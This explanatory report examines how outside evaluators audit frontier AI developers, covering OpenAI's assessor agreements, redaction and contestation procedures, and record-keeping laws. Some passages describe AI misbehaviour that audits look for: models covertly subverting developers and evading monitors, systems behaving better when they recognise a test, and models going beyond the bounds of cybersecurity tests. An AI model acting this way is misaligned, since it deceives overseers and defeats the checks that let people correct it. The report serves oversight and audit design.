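METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commented below the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is a fair description of the bargaining position of every evaluator that works by invitation.

### What OpenAI promised in September and signed in November

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mother Jones describes this as a commitment to "employee-like access".

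Anthropic's own agreement with METR, announced in October, is a useful benchmark. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing what they cover.

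Anthropic gives other evaluators less access, which it plans to divide into three tiers. SecureBio is in the first tier, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI writes that the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

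| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and authorised staff |
| Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help find and fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, through what Goodfire calls "deep access" |
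| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI's monitors detect such behaviour | For the first task, samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

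In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, which gives it more freedom than some earlier assessors had. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards or add evidence to them. METR will now look for failures that OpenAI may have missed. But METR and OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed on the second task, the test of the monitors. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they were still discussing its scope.

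Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests and red-teaming don't provoke subversion
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo and OpenAI agree on which models, periods and questions the access covers. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest candidates but has to send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI.

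An audit's findings can depend considerably on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 20 people worked on an evaluation and three of them know about a flaw in it. An auditor who interviews five at random has about a 60% chance of reaching at least one of the three. If the company picks the five, the auditor can't calculate the chance, and it may be zero.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can assess. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without enough evidence to reconstruct how Apollo reached it, but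 they will know that something is missing, and a journalist or lawmaker can ask OpenAI about it.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI pays Goodfire and Apollo, while METR and Transluce work without pay but may accept computing credits, according to Infobae. Full reports go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation and can speak to the assessors directly.

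### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or give each of them different terms. In a footnote the article cites, OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. Ideally, METR wanted outside researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

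Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four assessors credible, but he thinks the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and didn't mention the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

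OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. In passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company argues that assessors will have enough evidence and context to work independently and to find failures it hadn't anticipated. It expects more embedded assessments, and says some investigations need long on-site work with sensitive systems while others can rely on public documents. This is a reasonable argument for giving different assessors different access, but it doesn't explain why none of the four firms has the general access that METR has at Anthropic.

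The critics are right that these terms fall short of employee-level access, but the assessments may still find serious problems. Their main weakness is that they can miss problems outside the agreed scope. For example, Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months on platforms that its own risk assessment hadn't considered. An assessor limited to agreed models and questions would probably have missed that too.

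Most of the work also concerns how models behave during training and internal use, so it won't reconstruct an earlier release decision. Transluce may come closest, since it plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results of its alignment tests to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Three researchers who talked to outsiders

Staff interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The three disagree with the company about why it dismissed them.

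OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had switched on disappearing messages for their Signal chats with this person. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

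The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

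The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information was shared or which rule that broke. The link between Korbak's dismissal and METR comes from Korbak himself. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and any that have disappeared can no longer support either account.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in their letter. METR was still one of the four assessors in November, but its task was narrower than the one it had proposed.

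Whichever account is true, the dismissals could make employees more cautious with auditors. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired has good reason to say little in the next one. Clear written rules would help. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

METR has also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. These would protect employees less under a rule like Apollo's, because Apollo has to reveal a statement to OpenAI when asking it to confirm the statement. If Apollo has interviewed only a few people, OpenAI may be able to guess who made it.

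### Can auditors see more without creating new risks?

Developers have real reasons to limit access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards. The incidents are a good reason to control where outsiders run these models, but a much weaker reason to withhold documents from outsiders. Some documents do need protection, such as transcripts of dangerous biological tests.

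Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes because the same information may be useful both to competitors and for assessing risk. Companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. Anthropic doesn't give METR access to information about model architecture because it considers the risk of a leak high. Yet the researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that some new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. An assessor who can't examine the architecture may have to take the developer's word on whether a model's written reasoning still reveals what the model is doing.

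Customers' privacy is easier to protect. An auditor who wants to know how often a model helped with cyberattacks can have the company run an agreed search and return only counts and anonymised examples. The auditor then has to check the search, for instance by planting fake conversations that the search should find.

A redaction statement explains what kind of information is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusion. In 2025 METR compared the public and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report, drew partly on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such statements can protect trade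 secrets and hazardous details while giving readers a second opinion on what they can't see.

Such assurances about redactions are less useful to a later auditor with a different question. METR could honestly state that no unmentioned redaction was important to its conclusions about rogue deployments, but one of the removed details might still matter to someone who wants to know why a company released a particular model. A list of all redactions, with the subject of each and the reason for it, would let that person ask for the detail they need.

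A secure room lets auditors read sensitive material without taking it away. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it redacted.

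These precautions make it harder to copy documents, but they can't stop people from remembering a design. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing particularly sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Judging by Greenblatt's experience, auditors should be wary of relying on such summaries. A secure room can also weaken the audit's records. If an auditor's notes stay on the company's devices, anyone who later wants to check the audit has to ask the company for them.

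An independent custodian could solve that problem by keeping the notes, the unredacted report and a list of the redactions, as an escrow holder might keep a model's weights. The developer then couldn't quietly change or delete them, and a reviewer could later check whether a disputed passage really contained a trade secret. But a custodian can't supply evidence that the developer never deposited. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have the assessors' full reports, but it can't be an independent custodian because it answers to the board of OpenAI's foundation.

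## What procedure turns a disagreement into a challenge that counts?

An objection affects the decision only if someone has a duty to consider it and the power to act on it in time. Otherwise, an assessor may have good access and find a real mistake, but the developer can disagree and release the model on schedule.

### From a refused loan to a disputed evaluation

Most writing on contestability concerns automated decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) describes it as the mechanism for holding someone responsible when a decision falls short of the required standards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that an accountable party must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction. Such a forum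 can use a log as evidence, but having a log doesn't remove the need for the forum.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons et al., 2021) sets out how one person could contest a decision. The organisation tells the person about the decision and the right to contest it, explains the decision, and provides a way to trigger a review. This procedure suits a rejected loan applicant well, because the applicant knows about the refusal and has an obvious reason to object.

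A developer's evaluation has no such applicant. If it wrongly clears a model that can carry out cyberattacks, the future victims don't know they will be victims, and nobody can notify them. The developer holds most of the evidence, and few people could interpret it. Even for decisions about individuals, several of the policy submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed warned that people would struggle to contest the design of a complex and opaque system. The objector will therefore usually be a specialist acting for others, like the public defenders in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), who must scrutinise AI for their clients. A successful challenge also affects more people, since delaying a model affects everyone who would have used it.

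The burden of proof needs adjusting too. Hirsbrunner and colleagues want the operator of an AI system to show that a decision was fair, rather than the individual to prove that it wasn't. For an evaluation, it seems reasonable to ask the objector to identify a specific fault first, because otherwise anyone could hold up a release by expressing doubt. The developer, which has the evidence, should then have to show that its conclusion withstands the objection.

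The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, whose work Hirsbrunner and colleagues summarise, distinguish contestation rules from contestation standards. A rule fixes details in advance, such as the deadlines for complaining and responding, while a standard grants a right to contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers. A standard is of little use when a release is two weeks away, because the parties could spend both weeks arguing about procedure.

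Public documents rarely describe any such procedure. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, four showed independent validators, and one showed a way to contest an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail and could see only what was public. Some companies may therefore have undisclosed procedures, though outsiders can't use procedures they don't know about.

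### Thresholds and analysis fixed in advance

If nobody fixes the threshold before the test, each side can choose the standard that suits it after seeing the scores. OpenAI called its biology thresholds for GPT-5.6 "indicative" and didn't say how many the model had to pass, so a critic couldn't show that the company had broken its own rule.

Undefined terms cause the same trouble. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The argument didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind could, without discussing the evidence, reject any conclusion that depended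 on those figures.

Kaur derives the threshold for a clean test result from the costs of being wrong. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The clean result must multiply those odds by τ or less:

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and that an unsafe model would cause harm in 1% of attempts and an acceptable one in 0.5%. Someone who thinks an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a needless delay needs 458 clean, independent attempts before accepting release. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad needs 915. The 300 clean attempts in the earlier example, even if all were valid, would satisfy only someone who thinks an unsafe release is at most about 4.5 times as bad. A dispute that looks statistical may therefore be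 about how to weigh harm against delay. The parties can settle that more honestly before they know which ratio would clear the model.

Kaur proposes four reforms:

- Developers would pre-register the types of harm, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria.
- They would report the claim that their test supports. After 520 clean prompts, for example, a developer would state that the harm rate is probably below 0.57%, and not merely that it saw no harmful outputs.
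- Independent bodies would keep some test questions under controlled access, so that developers couldn't train on them.
- Independent evaluators would judge whether the test was large, broad and realistic enough for the claim.

The second reform also requires testers to try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability and report how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Without it, a critic can't tell whether an attack failed because the model lacks the ability or because the testers' method was too weak.

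These reforms would give critics much better grounds for objecting. They wouldn't by themselves oblige the developer to answer or postpone anything, so they cover only part of what a fair challenge needs.

Clinical trials show how pre-registration can become normal practice. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials whose organisers didn't register them before enrolling patients. A register needs someone who can withhold something the registrant wants. For AI, this could be a government customer or an insurer that refuses to rely on an unregistered evaluation. A drug trial normally keeps the treatment fixed, but people testing for a dangerous ability should keep improving their prompts and tools, because a weak attempt underestimates what the model can do. A registered plan should therefore set the minimum testing, and evaluators could try anything else as long as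 they report it and don't use it to cancel a bad result from the planned tests.

### A written decision with reasons

When a developer doesn't say why it released a model, a critic may refute an argument that played no part in the decision. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case couldn't establish whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research, so even correct objections might have no bearing on that decision.

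American courts have a useful rule for such cases. They generally judge a government agency's decision by the record and the reasons the agency gave at the time. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency hadn't explained why it rejected an airbags-only rule. The court refused to accept reasons that lawyers supplied later and sent the matter back to the agency.

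An adjudicator of AI evaluations could do the same. If a developer released a model because it failed a set of hacking tasks, and those tasks turn out to be broken, the developer shouldn't be able to defend the original decision by citing filters it never mentioned. It could still cite the filters as a reason to keep the model available, but it would have to make and explain a new decision.

An agency acts under a statute, which gives the court a standard to apply and lets affected people sue. For example, the Australian Law Reform Commission notes that a breach of natural justice is a ground for judicial review under a 1977 Australian statute. By contrast, a developer that releases a model under its own safety policy may have written the standard itself and can rewrite it before the next release.

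### Notice and time before release

English common law gives a person affected by a decision "prior notice and an effective opportunity to make representations" before it is made, in the words of Lord Justice Dyson, quoted in a Legal Action Group text. Without notice, people can object only after the launch, when reversing the decision would disappoint the developer's customers. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which was enough time to run tests but probably not to question the reasoning behind a release.

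The time needed for a review depends on the question. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, or roughly 78 working days in total. About eight people working full time could do this in two weeks, but they would have less time to learn from one another's findings. A narrow question can take much less time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

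Some releases deserve more procedure than others. According to a Canadian legal textbook published by Emond, an informal decision often requires only notice and a chance to respond, while formal tribunals must follow more elaborate rules. A developer could likewise give a few days' notice of a small update to a hosted model and several weeks' notice before publishing the weights of a much more capable one.

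### Who may object

Developers choose most of their critics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework half marks for letting third parties replicate its evaluations. The company promises to publish key materials and to ask outside experts for input, but it doesn't commit to having anyone reproduce or audit the results, and experts it doesn't ask have no right to an answer.

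If anyone can object, a popular model could attract thousands of complaints, some from competitors who would benefit from a delay. One solution is to accept objections from anyone but require each objector to name the disputed claim, the fault and the part of the decision that would change if they were right. The adjudicator could combine duplicates and reject objections that don't meet this requirement. Employees should be able to object confidentially, since they may be the only people who know that a test run is missing.

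### An adjudicator the developer doesn't control

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows how much can depend on the person who labels the outcomes. He proposes a sealed audit to deal with systems that behave better when they recognise a test. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of real tasks before they arrive, publishes a cryptographic commitment to the choice, and examines the outcomes afterwards. The system can't tell which tasks are in the sample.

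In his calculations, a system may fail at most 5% of tasks, and it passes a 400-task audit if it fails no more than 11. If a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognises every ordinary test and fails 60% less often on those tests, it wrongly passes 74% of ordinary audits but 0.2% of sealed ones.

But a sealed audit of this system would find about 24 failures. If the developer decides what counts as a failure and calls 13 of them harmless, the system passes. deVadoss therefore concludes that the adjudication must be independent, which he calls "an institutional requirement and not a statistical one". His numbers come from simulations and exact calculations, not from a real AI system, but the point about labelling doesn't depend on them.

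Independence has to cover appointment, pay and dismissal. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, both within the developer's own governance. As the practice matures, they want assessors to go to a government body if the developer's governance has failed to address those concerns. Until that last stage exists, the developer decides challenges to its own evaluation.

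A developer might accept a more limited arrangement in which an outside adjudicator decides the disputed facts, such as whether three partial attacks count as successes under the registered grading rule, and the developer decides what to do about them. If the adjudicator ruled against it, the developer could still release the model but could no longer claim that the model had passed.

### A duty to answer

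A developer with no duty to answer a technical complaint often does best to stay silent, because public interest soon fades. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, along with a plan and regular progress reports. They also want a developer that refuses an assessor's request for information to give the assessor its specific reason.

A developer should answer a challenge by a set deadline and address the objection itself. For example, describing how many tests it ran doesn't answer a complaint about its grading rule. The developer doesn't have to agree with the objection, and some disagreements will remain after both sides have given good reasons. For these cases, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that evaluators publish minority reports under their own names instead of averaging their views. A later auditor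 can then see which warning the developer had and why the developer rejected it.

### A rule for missing records

If missing records drop out of the analysis, a careless or dishonest developer has an advantage over one that keeps everything. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) marks a category "not applicable" when no suitable test exists for that type of system, so that readers don't mistake a missing measurement for a failure. This is sensible when nobody could have made the measurement, but it would be a bad rule for a record that the developer had promised to keep.

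Suppose a developer claims that a model succeeds in fewer than 2% of dangerous attempts. It ran 300 attempts but can produce transcripts for only 280, none of which shows a success. If the adjudicator ignores the other 20, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.1% and the claim stands. If the adjudicator counts them all as successes, the observed rate is 6.7% and the claim fails.

Neither rule is right in every case. A disk failure could explain the loss of 20 transcripts scattered at random across the tasks, but the loss of 20 from the two hardest tasks would look suspicious. A better rule is to presume against the developer but let it rebut the presumption. The developer could produce another organisation's copy of the logs, show that the loss had nothing to do with the results, or rerun the 20 attempts on the same checkpoint. If it can do none of these, the adjudicator should treat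 the claim as unproven, or as false if the developer deleted the records to hide them. This rule also gives developers a reason to keep the checkpoint.

### Retest, restrict, delay or withdraw

An adjudicator who can only publish an opinion has to rely on embarrassment to bring about change. Konrad and colleagues want every deployment to have triggers for restricting or withdrawing it, a named person who decides, and a record of how quickly that person acts. In their view, good performance elsewhere can't make up for lacking these measures or a way to appeal.

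A retest is appropriate when a fault, such as broken tasks, leaves the result uncertain. But a developer that can retest without limit will eventually pass by luck. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. deVadoss simulated systems that leave and re-enter service 24 times. When the unacceptable systems were right at the threshold of acceptability, repeating the same test at each re-entry led to at least one wrongful certification in 23% of the sequences. Halving the permitted error rate at every re-entry reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of acceptable systems got through, down from 94%. Capping the number of retests and publishing the count may be a more practical compromise.

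Restrictions suit a risk that comes from particular users or tools. The developer can limit access to vetted partners or disable the model's ability to run code. Delay makes sense when more testing or better safeguards could solve the problem, and withdrawal when they can't. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the adjudicator needs the power to delay publication.

### Two weeks before release, or three months after

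Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know more, it has become hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and it also applies to hearings. An early hearing can stop a release, while a later one can draw on evidence from real use.

In the earlier example, a developer reports no dangerous successes in 300 attempts at 30 hacking tasks. It has registered a limit of 2% on the upper bound, and its reviewer has two weeks before release.

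| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer sends the reviewer the registered plan, its draft decision, the scores and the transcripts. |
| 3 | The reviewer finds that six tasks never worked, and that the grader scored three partial attacks as failures. |
| 4 | The reviewer files an objection to the claim that the rate is below 2%. |
| 6 | The developer accepts the point about the broken tasks but disputes the partial attacks. |
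| 8 | The adjudicator applies the registered rule, which counts any unauthorised access. With three successes in 240 attempts, the upper bound is 3.2%. |
| 10 | The developer releases the model only to vetted partners and postpones general release until it has tested stronger safeguards. |

This works because the dispute is narrow and the records are ready on the first day. If the developer took a week to find the transcripts, the hearing would end before the reviewer could use them. Even with the records ready, the reviewer has no time to ask whether the 30 tasks were the right ones.

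Now suppose that the reviewer receives the same records on the day of release and reports three months later. The report identifies both faults and a more serious one, that no task covered attacks with stolen passwords. Complaints from victims show that several users have already used the model for such attacks. The developer can tighten the filters, close accounts and warn other likely victims, but can't undo the intrusions. Thousands of businesses may by now depend on the model, so withdrawing it would cause disruption that a delay before release would not have.

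The invented figures from the earlier illustration help compare the two hearings. In that illustration, a thorough audit avoided 3 units of harm if it reported when half the harm from a hosted model was still avoidable, and 0.6 units if the developer had published the weights. Suppose the three-month review does as well as that audit. A two-week review before release would avoid 4 of the 10 units of expected harm, even with only a 40% chance of finding the mistake, because none of the harm would have happened yet.

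On these figures, it is worth holding the early hearing instead of the later one if the delay causes a loss of less than 1 unit for a hosted model, or less than 3.4 for published weights. A hearing before the decision is therefore most valuable when the next step is irreversible or when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. A later hearing will often be enough for a routine update to a hosted model, particularly if the dispute depends on how people use it. The developer can also shorten the delay from an early hearing by starting it while final tests are still running.

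### Would review delay useful releases?

An objection that turns out to be wrong can sometimes delay a useful system, and the people who lose from the delay are easy to overlook. A hospital, for example, may have to wait for a better diagnostic tool. deVadoss shows that a regulator who counts only failures will never prefer keeping a deteriorating system to a more reliable fallback, however expensive the fallback is. Suppose an AI system fails on 20% of tasks and human staff fail on 1%. Switching to the staff avoids 19 failures per 100 tasks. But if their work costs the equivalent of 0.25 failures per task, the switch costs the equivalent of 25 failures to avoid those 19.

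An adjudicator should therefore count the benefits lost through delay as well as the harm avoided. Fixed deadlines also limit how long a mistaken objection can delay a release. If the adjudicator misses the deadline for a hosted model, the release could go ahead, because the developer can restrict the model later. A release of published weights should wait by default, but only until a firm final date, so that the adjudicator can't block it by doing nothing.

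### Can the procedure avoid becoming a formality?

A company can follow every step and learn nothing. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Konrad and colleagues point out that this gives a rejected applicant no meaningful way to appeal. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who constantly have to approve things may start approving them out of habit. Reviewers who receive a 200-page dossier before every minor update would probably do the same, which is another reason to save full hearings for important releases.

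Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring how long responses take and how challenges end. These figures would show if a developer never answers, but they can be hard to interpret. If 40 challenges change no decisions, the evaluations may be excellent or the procedure may be useless. An independent body could test the procedure by running it on a practice dossier with a known fault, such as a grading error that reverses the result. If the reviewers miss the fault, or find it and the practice decision stays the same, the procedure needs repair.

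## What do laws require developers to keep and disclose?

A developer usually loses little by ignoring an objection to its evaluation. A statute can change this by making the developer keep certain records, hand them over on demand and pay a fine if it refuses. The main laws in Europe and the United States impose such duties for documents, but they don't require a developer to keep the tested model in working order. They also rarely give a critic more than the right to complain to a regulator.

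### The main rules

| Rule and starting date | Who must comply | What they must keep or disclose | For how long | Who may demand it | Whether outsiders may contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including test reports | Ten years after release | National authorities | Anyone may complain to an authority |
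| EU AI Act, Article 19 (same dates) | The same providers, for logs they control | Logs that the system generates in use | At least six months | National authorities | Anyone may complain to an authority |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025; enforcement from August 2026) | Providers of such models, with exemptions for many open ones | Documentation of training, testing and evaluation results | Ten years for the EU representative of a foreign provider; otherwise no fixed period | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build on the model may complain |
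| EU Code of Practice (August 2025) | Companies that sign it | Detailed descriptions of evaluations, results and safeguards | At least ten years after release | The AI Office | No separate right |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, and originals of anything redacted | Five years for the originals | The attorney general; the state emergency office receives incident reports | Only the attorney general may sue |
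| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large developers, by a similar test | Much the same as in California | Five years for the originals | A new state office and the attorney general | No private right to sue |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | Internal controls | No period | Nobody, by law | No |

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for high-risk AI. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, and in August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to these dates.

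The two retention periods apply to different records. The technical documentation kept under Article 18 must include the test logs, the metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, so an authority can ask for evidence about the original evaluation ten years later. The logs kept under Article 19 come from the system's ordinary operation. If a rejected job applicant complains after seven months, an investigator may find the hiring tool's original test reports but no record of how the tool handled that application.

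A company also can't satisfy Article 18 by keeping only summaries. Authorities may request the data sets used for training and testing and, under stricter conditions, the source code. But neither article requires the model itself to remain available. In Siddiqui's list of retirements, the median time before a provider stops offering a model is about 16 months. If a provider followed that schedule, authorities would have more than eight and a half years in which they could read about the tests but might not be able to rerun them, and documents can't show how the model would have behaved under other conditions.

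Anyone who thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account. The complainant has no right to see the documentation or to argue against it at a hearing.

### What the EU asks of frontier models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, since power alone doesn't make a frontier model a high-risk system. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category.

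Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and test a model itself, through an interface or with the source code. It could, for example, rerun a disputed test with better prompts if the developer still had the checkpoint that was tested. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American regulator in the table has a comparable set of powers.

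The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, usually by the time of release. In the report, they must justify the decision to proceed and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would usually miss a rare result. If three of 300 attempts were dangerous successes, five random transcripts would include one only about 5% of the time. However, the companies must also supply any transcript that materially affects their understanding of the risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

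Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. An auditor may therefore find records in different forms at different companies.

Critics have little role in this system. A company that builds a product on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and the Commission's scientific panel can issue an alert, but a biologist who disputes an evaluation can do neither. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

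### California, New York and Illinois

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

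This rule requires developers to keep the redacted parts of a published document, but not transcripts or item-level scores that they never put in it. A company could therefore keep the unredacted report and delete the records of the runs behind it.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties under SB 53, by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). A watchdog can publish such a claim or take it to the attorney general, but it can't sue OpenAI under SB 53.

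New York nearly adopted a much better rule for auditors. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records until five years after the model's deployment ended. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to SB 53, and the replication duty doesn't appear to have survived. Even the earlier version wouldn't have guaranteed that others could rerun the tests, because it didn't require anyone to keep the model.

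The final New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These could show whether a company follows its procedures, but yearly audits are poorly timed for reviewing individual releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. An auditor who came each December would have reviewed both decisions too late to change them, though perhaps soon enough to restrict a hosted model.

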